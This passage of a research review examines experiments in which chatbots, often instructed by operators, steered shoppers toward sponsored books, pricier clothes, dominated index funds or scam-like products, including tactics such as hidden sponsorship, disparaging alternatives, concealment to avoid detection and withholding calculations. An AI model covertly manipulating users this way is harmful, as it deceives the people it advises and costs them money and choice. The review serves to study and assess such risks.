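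These findings are consistent if framing matters most when people have little other information. Someone choosing between imaginary medical programmes knows only what the text states, while a householder also knows the house and the bill. A first-time buyer who relies on a chatbot's summary of five pushchairs is more like the person choosing between medical programmes.

Evidence on timing is even thinner. Reminders have an uncorrected average *d* of 0.29, but the largest effect in that average came from a study of bedtime text messages to 46 teenagers. The messages had no significant effect on the whole group, and the meta-analysis used only the result for the 20 who were white. Text messages have helped people remember court dates, but that task is simpler because recipients already have a reason to attend and only need to remember.

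Fatigue and urgency matter more for a shop assistant that offers a one-click purchase to an exhausted parent. Popular belief in their effects goes beyond the research evidence. Hagger and colleagues (2016) tested in 23 laboratories whether a tiring mental task weakens self-control on the next one, and found an average *d* of 0.04. The tiring task took only minutes on a computer, so the result is weak evidence about a parent who has slept badly for weeks. Luguri and Strahilevitz's appeal to act now failed, but it concerned a service that nobody urgently needed. A deadline might work better on someone whose baby is due in three weeks.

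### What should carry over to a chatbot

Endorsement is the most likely to carry over, because a chatbot states its advice outright and gives reasons for it, while a pre-ticked box only hints at advice. The mild dark pattern labeled a button "recommended", and a chatbot could reproduce nearly all of that pattern in a sentence.

Default effects carry over less well to chatbots. Automatic enrolment is strong because employees who do nothing still get a pension, whereas a shopper has to act on a chatbot's recommendation to get the product. The review by Szaszi and colleagues includes a case in which fewer patients attended a colonoscopy when a clinic posted them an appointment than when they had to book their own. Unlike automatic enrolment, the posted appointment still required patients to act, because those who did nothing missed the examination. Results from pensions should therefore apply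 more to subscriptions that a chatbot renews, or to savings that it moves without asking each time, than to products it only suggests.

What people already want can also affect how well a nudge works. Conti and colleagues cite research in which a nudge's success depended on whether the person already wanted the option, but not on whether the nudge was disclosed. Government letters often try to get people to do something they have been putting off. People using a shopping assistant have usually decided to buy and don't much mind which of several similar products they get, so it should be easier to move them from one to another. This may partly explain why a persuasive chatbot had such a large effect in the e-book experiment, equivalent to a *d* of about 1.

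Nudges vary widely in their effects, which makes them hard to predict but could help a business that tests many of them. Replication Index reports that Maier and colleagues' model, which estimates an average effect of 0.04, implies a standard deviation of 0.3 between the true effects of different nudges. The best of five nudges drawn at random from this distribution would have an average effect of about 0.39. That is the most testing could achieve, because much of the variation is between behaviours and settings that a business can't choose, and identifying the best nudge takes many customers. Still, a chatbot with millions of conversations can run such tests far more cheaply than a government can print letters, so its nudges could have a substantial effect even if the average nudge has almost none.

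Few of these experiments let people question the nudge. The recipient of a letter, for example, could not ask why the sender preferred one option. A chatbot's user can ask about the cheaper pushchair, demand a comparison or say that the recommendation sounds like an advertisement. Such questions could weaken a default by drawing the user's attention back to the alternatives. They could also strengthen it, because the same model writes the answers under the same instructions and can use each question to choose which objection to address next.

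## Can a chatbot change what people buy?

In three shopping experiments, researchers randomly assigned people to different kinds of sales help, including chatbots instructed to steer their choices. In each experiment, the chatbot changed what people picked or how much they spent. It is harder to say whether the buyers lost anything, because most of the choices were a matter of taste.

### Five ways to offer an e-book

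In the largest of these experiments, Salvi and colleagues recruited 2,012 American adults who regularly read e-books. Each participant chose one title from a catalogue of 5,495, expecting to receive it afterwards. The catalogue came from Goodreads users' lists of the best books of the 2010s and 2020s, and Kindle prices ranged from $2.99 to $10.

No publisher had paid for anything. Software picked a fifth of the books at random to be sponsored, so these were on average as good as the others, and about 20 percent of participants would choose one by chance.

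One group used an ordinary search page, which listed ten books at a time with two sponsored ones at the top. The other four groups chatted with a language model that fetched five books per request and displayed them in a swipeable row. In the placement group, the sponsored book came first, but every book kept its catalogue description.

In the persuasion group, the model wrote the descriptions itself. Its system prompt told it to "strongly nudge the user" toward sponsored books and never to mention the sponsorship. The labelled group faced the same persuasion but saw a warning beforehand and a "Sponsored" tag on the promoted books. In the concealment group, the model had to persuade without arousing suspicion, partly by keeping its descriptions similar in length.

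| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias | Detection accuracy | Kept the book over $1 | Change after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books on top | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% | 33.1% | −1.2 pp |
| Chat, sponsored book first | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% | 30.3% | −3.2 pp |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% | 37.6% | −5.2 pp |
| Persuasion, labels and a warning | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% | 38.7% | −5.0 pp |
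| Persuasion with concealment | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% | 38.2% | −5.2 pp |

Replacing the search page with a chat made little difference by itself, and the 4.4-point gap between those two groups could be due to chance. Instructing the chatbot to persuade added another 34 points. Concealment removed a good part of that gain, but the imaginary sponsors' books still sold at about twice the rate expected by chance.

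The rate was 5.7 points lower with the labels and the warning, but the difference was not statistically significant. The margin of error runs from a 15-point reduction to a 4-point increase, so labels may help somewhat. They clearly did not cancel the persuasion, which matters for disclosure rules.

Participants in the chat groups each talked to one of five models, again assigned at random: three American (OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro) and two Chinese (Qwen3 235b and DeepSeek v3.2). All five models followed the instruction, and with each of them, participants chose sponsored books far more often than expected by chance. In the persuasion group, the share choosing a sponsored book ranged from 48 percent with GPT-5.2 to 68 percent with Claude Opus 4.5. With only about 80 people per model, none of the differences between models was significant after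 correction for the number of comparisons.

Salvi and colleagues emphasize that persuasion led to nearly three times the rate seen on the search page, but that page was a weak comparison because it moved sponsored books to the top without adding sales copy. The experiment also had no group that read the model's persuasive descriptions on an ordinary web page, so some of the 39-point gap may come from good copywriting rather than conversation. Conversation probably contributed something, since the model could connect a book to tastes the reader had just described, but the experiment can't show how much.

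### What the buyers noticed

After choosing a book, participants said whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes then picked out the books the system seemed to favour. "Detection accuracy" is the share of those books that were sponsored, and anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

The scores are low mainly because so few people reported a bias. In the persuasion group, 22 percent did, and on average 80 percent of the books they picked out were sponsored, so their suspicions were usually well founded. On the search page, 12 percent reported a bias, and on average only 24 percent of their picks were sponsored, which is close to guessing.

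The question about bias measures how many people felt that something was wrong, but more people may have noticed which book the chatbot preferred. In the labelled group, 60 percent reported no bias, even though they had read a warning and seen the tags. They probably did not all overlook the labels. Salvi and colleagues suggest that participants registered the labels without connecting them to the chatbot's arguments, and some may not count open promotion as "bias". In the other groups, too, a reader could have noticed the chatbot's enthusiasm for one book and taken it for an honest opinion.

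Noticing may not help much anyway. In January 2024, Werner and colleagues ran an early, simpler experiment with 528 people in Britain. Participants chatted for up to ten minutes with a GPT-4 shopping assistant about two Haruki Murakami novels, *Norwegian Wood* and *Kafka on the Shore*, and then made a hypothetical choice of which to buy. The assistant subtly favoured one novel with some participants and the other with the rest.

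The assistant's system prompt included an instruction not to lie, and participants knew that the assistant served a seller who preferred to sell some books over others. Even so, 39 percent did not notice the steering, although participants earned £2 for a correct answer about it. Werner and colleagues estimate that 36 percent of participants would have picked the other novel if the assistant had favoured it. People who noticed the steering were still affected, but somewhat less.

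The 36 percent figure compares two assistants that pushed in opposite directions, so the effect relative to neutral advice is smaller. If a neutral assistant would have split participants evenly, the steering moved about 18 percent of them in either direction. In the choice formula, this equals raising the favoured novel's score by about 0.75. The equivalent increases in the e-book experiment are about 1.0 with concealment and 1.8 with open persuasion. Werner and colleagues also wanted their assistant to be subtle, so their result fits fairly well with the one Salvi and colleagues got from concealment two years later, with newer models and more books.

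### Caveats, flat descriptions and praise

Salvi and colleagues analysed the 1,207 conversations from the three persuasion groups to find out how the models had persuaded people. Two researchers read samples and defined eleven tactics, six for promoting a book and five for criticising one. Three language models then coded every description, and a tactic counted only when all three found it. Their combined results closely matched those of the human coders on a test set of 75 descriptions.

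In the plain persuasion group, superlatives and emotional language were 96 percentage points more common in descriptions of sponsored books than in descriptions of other books. The models also linked sponsored books to the reader's tastes 65 points more often and wrote 67 more words about them. Descriptions of the other books were more likely to include caveats and warnings, by 55 points, and to read like a flat genre label, by 42 points. Demonstrably false praise was rare, with a difference of only 3 points. In the labelled group, the models occasionally presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

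The researchers then looked at which tactics were associated with readers choosing the sponsored book. Readers were 21 points more likely to choose it when the model attached caveats to all the rival books and none to the sponsored one than when the model treated all the books equally. The difference was 19 points for flat descriptions and 12 points for links to the reader's tastes. Praise had no significant association with readers' choices.

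Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models influence buyers more by making the alternatives look worse than by making the sponsored product look better. The evidence that praise matters less is thin, because nearly every sponsored book got lavish praise, leaving hardly any conversations without it for comparison. Praise could be essential to the sale and still show no association with it. Salvi and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they attribute the result to a ceiling effect.

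The figures for caveats are also associations, because the models chose their own tactics in each conversation. Suppose a reader asks for a cosy mystery, and the search returns five books, of which only the sponsored one fits. The model can truthfully warn that the other four are too dark, but the reader would probably choose the sponsored book even without the warnings. Caveats would then be associated with sales even if they had no effect. An experiment could settle this by forbidding the model to use caveats in a random half of its conversations.

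The concealment group provides somewhat firmer evidence, because here random assignment did change the models' tactics. The instruction to be subtle cut the difference in flat descriptions from 42 points to 8, in caveats from 55 to 38, and in links to the reader's tastes from 65 to 33. Sales of sponsored books fell by about 20 points, and the changes in tactics could account statistically for more than half of that drop. But the instruction changed several tactics at once, so we can't tell which of them mattered.

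Werner and colleagues reproduce a conversation in which a model uses a reader's own words to argue against their first preference. The reader liked fantasy and crime novels most, but the assistant had instructions to favour *Norwegian Wood*, which is neither. The assistant conceded that *Kafka on the Shore* was closer to fantasy, then asked whether it was exciting to read outside one's usual genres. When the reader agreed, it replied that "given your adventurous spirit", *Norwegian Wood* might be particularly compelling. It later warned that the loose ends in *Kafka on the Shore* could be frustrating. Little in this is false, and a good bookseller might say much of it, but the assistant would have found reasons for *Norwegian Wood* whatever the reader had said.

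### Spending more money

*The price of advice* (Zac and Gal, 2025), a working paper from the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, tested with real purchases whether a chatbot makes people spend more. Neither book experiment could show this, because the participants weren't paying. Zac and Gal gave 265 people €15 each to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and let them keep whatever they didn't spend. One group used standard online search. The others had help from ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, or a customized ChatGPT told to steer them toward more expensive products within the budget.

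All three chatbot groups spent more than the search group. The increase was largest with the customized ChatGPT, averaging more than one euro, or about 7 percent of the budget. In a ProMarket article on the experiment, Zac and Gal quote two of this chatbot's attempts to sell a better black T-shirt. In one, it asked whether the shopper wouldn't want something "a little more premium". In the other, it offered cheaper shirts and then suggested paying more for one that would last longer, because this "might save you in the long run".

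The extra money did not buy products with higher Amazon customer ratings. Zac and Gal conclude that the chatbots raised prices without improving value. Ratings are a rough proxy for quality, though. People who rate a €6 T-shirt probably expect less of it than people who rate a €14 one, so two shirts can have the same rating even if their cloth and stitching differ. The ratings make it less likely that shoppers got something better for their money, but they don't rule it out.

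Trust does not explain the extra spending. People who used a chatbot reported less trust than people who used search, and found the task harder. The e-book readers, however, rated their chats about 4.1 on a five-point scale and the search page about 3.8. The software may explain the difference, since the e-book chatbot was built into its shop and displayed the products itself.

Zac and Gal attribute the higher spending to which products the chatbots showed and how they described them. Amazon's search tends to put best sellers first, while the chatbots directed attention to established "top brands", which often cost more. In large-scale simulations, a few of these brands took most of the top places. The chatbots instructed to steer shoppers also used slightly warmer language. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers randomly assigned the shopping tool, not the brands or the wording,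 so the experiment does not isolate the effect of either. A chatbot may also treat a budget of €15 as a target, while a shopper on a search page sees the €6 shirt next to the €14 one. Researchers could test this by asking some shoppers not to tell the chatbot their budget.

The groups with the ordinary versions of ChatGPT and Gemini are perhaps the most interesting, because nobody had told those chatbots to sell anything. Werner and colleagues had warned that a model may steer people toward products that are over-represented in its training data, even if nobody intended it. A shop that adds a standard model to its website could raise its customers' spending by accident, and would have little reason to correct the mistake.

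### From the laboratory to the shop

Very little was at stake in these choices. Salvi and colleagues asked participants to choose between keeping the book and taking a $1 bonus, and about two thirds took the dollar, although the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40. In a pilot that offered $2, almost everyone took the cash. Most participants were therefore choosing among things worth less than a dollar to them, and they had little reason to resist a confident recommendation. Someone spending €289 on a pushchair has much more reason to read independent reviews, which the e-book participants were told not to look up.

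Participants also faced different incentives and constraints from real shoppers. Those in the e-book experiment earned a flat $2 for about eleven minutes, so taking longer to decide lowered their hourly pay, and they had to pick something to finish the experiment. Werner and colleagues' participants had to talk to the assistant before they could choose. In a real shop, people can ignore the chatbot, close the window or come back next week, and some of the customers it persuades would otherwise have bought nothing.

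Each experiment lasted a single session, so Salvi and colleagues could not test how the chatbot's influence changes over many purchases. They suggest that customers might start to discount its advice after disappointing purchases, but that a run of good recommendations could equally build the trust that leads customers to accept a bad one. They also note that a real advertiser would match products to likely buyers instead of promoting them at random, which could make persuasion stronger.

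Most of the chatbots in these experiments were instructed to steer people's choices. The exceptions were the ordinary versions of ChatGPT and Gemini and the chatbot in the e-book placement group. The e-book persuasion prompt told the model not to be afraid to be explicit. In two of the groups it added that participants had consented to deception, which a shop could not truthfully write. The labelled group's prompt left this line out, but that seems to have made little difference, since the models there used nearly the same tactics. The 61 percent is best read as what current models can achieve when an operator asks for hard selling, and it doesn't measure how often operators do so.

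Some evidence from outside the laboratory suggests that ordinary recommendations have smaller effects. *From Prompt to Purchase* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026) followed people who had agreed to share their web browsing and their conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. When an assistant recommended a brand to someone who had shown no recent interest in it, the person searched for the brand on Google in the following week in 7.2 percent of cases, compared with 2.9 percent in similar periods before the conversation. Visits to a retailer's page for the brand rose from 0.8 to 1.8 percent of cases.

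Competing brands that the assistant had not named in the same reply gained much less, at least in searches and in visits to the brands' own sites. This makes it unlikely that people were merely shopping more that week. But without random assignment, Iannelli and Ai cannot rule out that people were leaning toward the recommended brand before the assistant mentioned it. Both work for Scrunch AI, the company that runs the panel, and they could see page visits but not purchases. Their figures are also hard to compare with the laboratory results, because a laboratory participant has to choose one of five books, while most people who ask an assistant about running watches won't buy one within the week.

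### Did the buyers lose anything?

The $1 bonus was meant to test whether people valued what the chatbot had sold them. Between 30 and 39 percent of each group kept the book, with no significant differences between groups. If the models had merely pressured people into clicking, those in the persuasion groups should have been more likely to take the dollar. Salvi and colleagues infer that the models genuinely convinced people.

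This comparison is between groups rather than between sponsored books and the rest, so it is not very sensitive. Persuasion moved about 39 percent of participants to a sponsored book. If those people had been 12 percentage points less likely than the others to keep their books, the group's average would have fallen by less than 5 points, which is just within the margin of error. The observed difference was in the opposite direction, so a large loss is unlikely, but the experiment could have missed a modest one.

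Participants' conviction is also weak evidence that they benefited. They decided whether to keep the book before reading any of it, and they knew about it largely from the chatbot. A model that oversells a mediocre novel makes people more likely to choose it and more likely to turn down a dollar for it. The survey questions about how well the book would suit them and whether they would read it soon have the same weakness. Asking participants a month later whether they had finished the book and whether they had liked it would provide better evidence. That would have been difficult here because the researchers found after collecting the data that they couldn't deliver the e-books, so they paid participants the price of the book instead.

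Participants chose between the book and the dollar bonus again after learning the purpose of the experiment and which books were sponsored. In the persuasion group, 26 of the people who had kept their book, about one in six, now took the dollar, and 5 people switched from the dollar to the book. In the search page group, 10 switched to the dollar and 5 to the book. So some participants regretted their choice once they knew how they had come to make it. They may have decided the book was worse than they had thought, or they may have resented the deception and punished it at a cost of less than a dollar. Most of those who had kept their book kept it again.

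So the typical e-book reader quite possibly lost nothing. All the books came from lists of readers' favourites, the five on offer were the closest matches to the reader's request, and the model promoted one of them at random. Moving someone from one well-liked thriller to another does little harm. A real shop may promote a product because it is overpriced or sells badly, and then the same push would do the buyer more harm. The extra euro in Zac and Gal's experiment is a small loss of this kind, unless the more expensive clothes were better in ways that the ratings didn't capture.

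The harm to authors and publishers whose books weren't sponsored is clearer. Their books made up 78 percent of choices on the search page but 39 percent when the chatbot tried to persuade shoppers, although they were just as good as the sponsored ones. Zac and Gal worry that competition could suffer in a similar way, because new or cheaper brands will struggle to reach customers if chatbots keep recommending established ones. That can eventually hurt buyers too, through higher prices and less choice, even if no single purchase was a mistake.

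To show that a chatbot can harm the person it advises, researchers need a choice where one option is worse whatever the person's tastes. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) offered people two index funds, one strictly worse than the other.

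## Can a chatbot change what people do with their money?

An index fund holds the shares that make up a stock-market index, so two funds that follow the same index earn the same return before fees. If one of them leaves the investor with less money whatever the market does, it is a dominated option, and researchers can count it as a mistake each time someone chooses it.

Many people already ask chatbots about money. Greubel and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of 836 British retail investors, in which 54 percent had used AI to get investment information and 43 percent said they would use it when deciding where to invest.

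### Two funds on the same index

The experiment ran online in April and May 2026 with 3,700 participants, of whom 2,300 played investors and the others played banks or advisers. Each investor received 100 units of play money, worth 25 pence, in each of six periods. They decided once how much of every 100 to put into an index fund, with a minimum of 15, and the rest went into a savings account that paid no interest. In each period the index had a 70 percent chance of rising by 30 percent and a 30 percent chance of falling by 10 percent.

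Investors saw the exact fees only after they had set the amount. Fund A charged 2 units per payment plus 9 percent of the final value, while Fund B charged 6 units per payment plus 3 percent of the final value.

Once the amount an investor pays in is fixed, there is no trade-off between the two funds. Suppose the investor pays in 45 units per period. Fund A invests 43 of them and returns 91 percent of what they grow into, which is equivalent to investing 43 × 0.91 = 39.13 units with no final fee. Fund B invests 39 and returns 97 percent, which is equivalent to investing 37.83 units. Both funds follow the same index, so every unit grows by the same factor, and A returns more however the index performs.

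Larger payments favour B, because its flat charge of 6 units matters less.

| Paid in per period | Fund A, after both fees | Fund B, after both fees | Better fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 11.83 | 8.73 | A |
| 45 | 39.13 | 37.83 | A |
| 66 | 58.24 | 58.20 | A |
| 67 | 59.15 | 59.17 | B |
| 100 | 91.18 less 2.00 = 89.18 | 91.18 | B |

The funds break even where (*x* − 2) × 0.91 = (*x* − 6) × 0.97, which gives *x* = 4 / 0.06, or about 66.7 units.

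Choosing the wrong fund cost investors very little. With average market returns, the six payments grow to about 11.1 times a single payment, so the mistake cost someone paying in 45 units about 4 pence and someone paying in 100 units about 6 pence. The study paid participants £4.46 on average, so losses this small gave investors little reason to calculate which fund was better. The loss is more realistic as a share of the final value. An investor who pays in 100 units loses about 2 percent, which would be roughly £1,100 on a £50,000 pension pot.

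### How far advice moved the choice

Investors without advice chose the better fund 63.7 percent of the time. Others could first exchange up to ten messages with a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. The chatbot promoted the better fund to some investors and the worse one to others, at random. Other groups talked to either a chatbot described as their bank's or a human adviser who earned £2.50 if the investor chose a particular fund.

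| Source of advice | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrally presented chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% | 52.8 pp |
| Bank's chatbot | 90.0% | 35.2% | 54.8 pp |
| Lay human adviser | 80.1% | 48.8% | 31.3 pp |
| Professional human adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% | 43.8 pp |

The neutrally presented chatbot could cut the share of investors making a mistake from 36 to 13 percent, or raise it to 66 percent. In the choice formula used earlier, that means raising the better fund's score by about 1.4 or lowering it by about 1.2. The e-book chatbots shifted scores by about 1.8 when they persuaded openly and 1.0 when they concealed it. The fund chatbot was also told to be subtle, and its effect in both directions was larger than that of the e-book chatbots that concealed their persuasion. However,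 people may resist more when a mistake costs them more than a few pence.

The experiment had no group with a chatbot that was free to recommend either fund. But the model that led two thirds of its users into a mistake was able to identify the better fund. When Greubel and colleagues tested it separately on 1,000 randomly drawn amounts, it was right 99 percent of the time. A chatbot without a sales target would therefore probably have helped investors about as much as the one that promoted the better fund.

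The chatbot's instructions made it hard for investors to get the right answer. Under the system prompt, the model had to keep replies to three short sentences and "subtly steer" anyone who seemed undecided or asked for a recommendation. It had to avoid calculations unless the investor asked for a simple one. If an investor asked for all the possible payouts, it had to reply that this was not possible. An investor could work out the right answer with two multiplications, but had to know which ones to request. Unlike the prompt in the Murakami experiment, this one had no rule against false statements.

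Greubel and colleagues told investors that a participant representing the bank would receive a bonus that depended on the investors' choice, and expected this to make them trust the bank's chatbot less. The disclosure made no detectable difference. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, investors who knew of the bank's interest chose the better one 0.8 percentage points more often, with a margin of error from about 7 points less often to 9 points more often. The disclosure may therefore have helped modestly, but by far less than the 29 points by which the chatbot's steering had reduced choices of the better fund.

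The disclosure also left out how large the bonus was and which fund would trigger it, so investors could not tell which way to correct the advice. If they had ignored the chatbot, they would have relied on their own judgement, which was wrong more than a third of the time. A notice that the bank earns more from fund A would have been a stronger test.

### Knowledgeable investors were not safe

The 63.7 percent average combines two groups with very different results. For investors who had put at least 67 units per period into the fund, B was better, and 87.7 percent chose it without advice. For those who had put in less, A was better, but only 28.1 percent chose it without advice, below the 50 percent expected from guessing.

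Most people in both groups chose B. Greubel and colleagues suggest that these people may have followed the familiar rule of choosing the lower management fee, which happens to work for large payments. Many of the correct answers may therefore have come from this rule.

The investors who paid in less had the most to gain from good advice. When the chatbot promoted the better fund, the share of them who chose it rose from 28.1 percent to 74.4 percent with the neutral presentation and to 85.6 percent when the chatbot was presented as the bank's own.

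Those who paid in more tended to be more financially literate and more willing to take risks, and they had the most to lose. Their share of correct choices fell from 87.7 percent to about 48 percent when a chatbot promoted the worse fund, but only to 70.5 percent when human lay advisers did. Greubel and colleagues conclude that financial literacy alone may not protect people from biased advice. Their evidence supports this to a point, but if many of these investors were following a rule of thumb, they may have been easy to talk out of it. The experiment did not separate out those who had worked out the two multiplications, so we don't know whether they could still be persuaded.

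### Chatbots and human advisers

Human advice pushed investors in the same directions, but lay advisers were clearly less effective than the bank's chatbot, by 9.9 points when promoting the better fund and 13.6 points when promoting the worse one. Because ordinary survey participants may not know how to sell a fund, the researchers added a smaller group of 200 investors whose advisers had listed financial adviser as their job on Prolific, the recruitment site.

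The professionals steered investors almost as effectively as the chatbots did. When professionals promoted the worse fund, 38.4 percent of investors still chose the better one, compared with 34.8 percent for the two chatbot groups combined, a difference that chance could explain. When they promoted the better fund, 82.2 percent chose it, compared with 88.6 percent for the chatbots, which is only weak evidence of a gap. The experiment supports the claim that a small, cheap model can steer investors about as well as a professional, but it does not establish that the model is better.

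In the transcripts, investors most often sent only one message, whether to a chatbot or a human adviser, so most of this steering took very little conversation. Chatbots wrote longer replies and mentioned fees in 91 percent of conversations, compared with 81 percent for human advisers. Human advisers used more varied arguments and a warmer tone. None of these differences statistically explained the chatbots' advantage.

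A rating of overall persuasiveness accounted for more of the gap in success between chatbots and human advisers. GPT-5 mini read each transcript, without being told who the adviser was, and scored the advice from 1 to 9. Chatbots averaged 6.22 and human advisers 4.73. Adjusting for this score reduced the gap in success from 12.2 points to 2.2, although 6.3 points remained when the analysis also included measures of language such as tone.

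This explains little, because it amounts to saying that people follow advice that is persuasive. The model that rated the advice also wrote the chatbots' advice, and it may have favored its own style. The researchers got similar results with a rater from another company, Claude Haiku 4.5, but that model could also favor machine-written prose. Investors also knew whether they were talking to an AI or a person, and this alone could have influenced them. Greubel and colleagues cite an experiment by Christoph Merkle (2025) in which people were more likely to follow investment recommendations from ChatGPT than from a financial professional.

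Conflicts of interest in financial advice are much older than chatbots. In India, Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2017) found that life-insurance agents who earned commissions recommended unsuitable policies that were strictly dominated by others. Egan (2019) found that brokers in one market sold the more expensive of otherwise identical securities when they earned more by doing so. Linnainmaa and colleagues (2021) found that advisers held the same costly products themselves, which suggests that some believe in what they sell.

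A bank's chatbot should be compared with the advisers people actually have, some of whom earn commissions. The chatbot makes it easier for the bank to act on its own interest, because a single line in a system prompt applies to every customer at once, while commissions work through thousands of advisers who differ in skill and perhaps in scruples. But that line is written down, so an auditor with access to the prompt could find it more easily than a pattern in the behaviour of a sales force.

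### Scams, subscriptions and overpriced gadgets

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested worse harms than the mild one of a dominated index fund. Of its 233 participants, 116 dealt with what the study calls financial decisions, which were shopping decisions: choosing a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication and an online clothes shop. The others dealt with emotional problems such as a conflict with a friend.

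Each shopping problem included a prewritten request from a fictional user and four unbranded options. The first met the user's needs and budget. The second had signs of a scam, such as a low price, few reviews and sale by pre-order only. The third cost more than the budget and did more than the user had asked for. The fourth was cheap at first but tied the user to a subscription. Participants rated all four options, talked with a GPT-4o assistant for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

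A neutral assistant had instructions to act for the user's benefit. A manipulative one had a hidden target, always one of the three harmful options. Its prompt set a reward of 100 points for steering the user to that target, 50 for another harmful option and none for the best option. A third assistant had the same goal plus a list of eleven tactics, including flattery, false urgency and invented evidence. All three received information about the participant's personality.

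| Change in the top-rated option | Neutral | Manipulative | Manipulative with tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Moved toward the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Kept a choice that included the best option | 16.7% | 9.6% | 11.4% |
| Kept a harmful option | 23.3% | 23.7% | 24.6% |

These figures come from the study's results section, where each column adds up to 100 percent. The abstract of an early version gives 35.8 percent for harmful switches with the neutral assistant and 62.3 percent with the plain manipulative one, but these percentages do not fit the rest of the data. The abstract of the December 2025 revision omits them. It reports that the odds of rating the hidden target above the best option were about five and eight times as high with the two manipulative assistants as with the neutral one, and it describes the findings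 as preliminary.

The first row includes people who switched from one harmful option to another, so the sum of the second and third rows is a clearer measure. After the conversation, the best option was first or tied for first in 48 percent of cases with the neutral assistant, and in only 15 or 16 percent with the manipulative ones.

The list of tactics made no significant difference to the choices. The model could evidently persuade people without it, as it did in the fund experiment, where the prompt suggested no arguments. In comments afterwards, 13 percent of those who had used the plain manipulative assistant mentioned signs of influence without being asked, compared with 29 percent of those whose assistant had the tactics. That difference could be due to chance, but it is weak evidence that manipulation may be easier to spot when the assistant has a list of tactics.

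Participants in this study had no money at stake, because they chose for an imaginary user and bought nothing. Someone paying for a pre-order with their own money might suspect a scam and not rate it 7 out of 10. The study also had no group that chose without an assistant, so its results do not show how much of the difference between assistants came from the neutral one helping and how much from the others doing harm. Greubel and colleagues provide firmer evidence, because their investors' choices had at least some effect on what they earned. Google DeepMind has also tested manipulation in financial decisions, in an experiment described later.

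### Advice from a chatbot with nothing to sell

For most people who ask a general-purpose chatbot about money, the danger is unsuitable advice rather than a bank's sales pitch. Advice is unsuitable when it does not fit a person's income, goals, debts or need for cash, factors that financial law often requires professional advisers to consider.

Language models that give financial advice seem to base it on too few of a client's characteristics. Ross and Lo (2026) call this "heuristic collapse" in *One Size Fits None*, and Greubel and colleagues summarize the finding as excessive reliance on a client's risk tolerance and little response to other relevant characteristics. In a workshop paper, also called *One Size Fits None*, GPT-4o advised 1,000 invented clients and behaved like a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a recommendation. For example, if two clients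 both say they can live with losses, but one is saving for retirement in thirty years and the other for a deposit on a flat next spring, a model that relies mainly on risk tolerance could recommend shares to both.

*AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk*, from King's College London, compares the portfolios that human advisers and AI systems chose for the same ten fictional wealthy clients. The human advisers tended to project their own investment preferences onto the clients. Most of the AI systems chose more cautious portfolios and responded less to differences between clients, though one version of GPT-5.2 closely matched the overall pattern of the human recommendations. Baeckstrom and Matkovskyy estimate that the more cautious portfolios would leave clients with about 1 to 7 percent less wealth after twenty years, with slightly smaller ups and downs. Some clients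 would accept that trade-off, so choosing a cautious portfolio is not a mistake in the way that choosing a dominated fund is.

The advice also depends on how people ask. Taha Choukhmane and colleagues found that a model recommended more shares in response to prompts written by men and by people with more financial knowledge, according to MIT Sloan. Over a working life, the difference would leave women and less knowledgeable users with 4 percent less money at age 60, a gap of roughly $50,000. In *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, Zheng found that irrelevant details in a prompt changed GPT models' recommendations even when the models' probability estimates stayed close to correct.

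In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) tested whether 64 participants could tell good advice from bad. Each participant played an investor described in a short story, such as a cautious person who wants steady dividends. A chatbot interviewed them about their preferences and then discussed a series of companies with them. A financial expert had scored how well each company's shares suited each investor, so the researchers could compare the participants' rankings of the companies with the expert's.

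The chatbot often interviewed people about as well as a human adviser would, although it struggled when their wishes conflicted. Its advice improved investors' choices when it had understood them correctly, but otherwise had little effect or led them toward unsuitable shares. In a second comparison, participants preferred an extroverted chatbot to a conscientious one and felt more emotional trust in it, even though it gave worse advice. The extroverted character was also defined as low in conscientiousness, so the result doesn't show that friendliness itself makes advice worse. Andrew Lo, one of the researchers behind the work on heuristic collapse, complained in an interview with MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, that the models deliver good and bad financial advice with equal confidence.

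In the fund experiment, investors rated the neutrally presented chatbot slightly higher when it promoted the better fund (4.08 out of 5) than when it promoted the worse one (3.75). Greubel and colleagues suggest that unusually low ratings could prompt a firm to review its chatbot's advice. But the difference is small, and Takayanagi and colleagues found the opposite pattern, so ratings alone would be an unreliable way to detect bad advice.

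Their other proposal is more promising. Before a chatbot recommends a product, the firm would check whether an equivalent one would leave the customer better off in every case. If so, the chatbot could recommend the worse product only if the firm had recorded a reason specific to that customer. Software could make this check instantly for the two funds in the experiment. The check would not protect the person saving for a flat, because a chatbot could still recommend a good share fund a few months before the deposit is due.

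## Does tailoring the message to the person make it work better?

A chatbot can describe the same pushchair or fund differently to every customer. This helps the seller only if different descriptions work better on different customers and the chatbot can tell which description will work better on each.

Suppose a shop can frame a product in two ways. Frame A raises sales by 8 percentage points among half the customers and lowers them by 2 among the rest, and frame B does the reverse. Using either frame for everyone raises sales by an average of 3 points. A chatbot that always picked the better frame for each customer would raise them by 8 points. One that picked correctly 70 percent of the time would raise them by 0.7 × 8 − 0.3 × 2 = 5 points.

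The gain from tailoring is smaller when customers are more alike. If the right frame adds 4 points and the wrong one adds 2, a single frame averages 3 points, perfect matching adds 4, and matching that is right 70 percent of the time adds 3.4. Tailoring can even lose sales compared with using one frame for everyone. If frame A in the original example suits 85 percent of customers, the shop gains 6.5 points by showing it to everyone, but only 5 by using a chatbot that picks the right frame 70 percent of the time.

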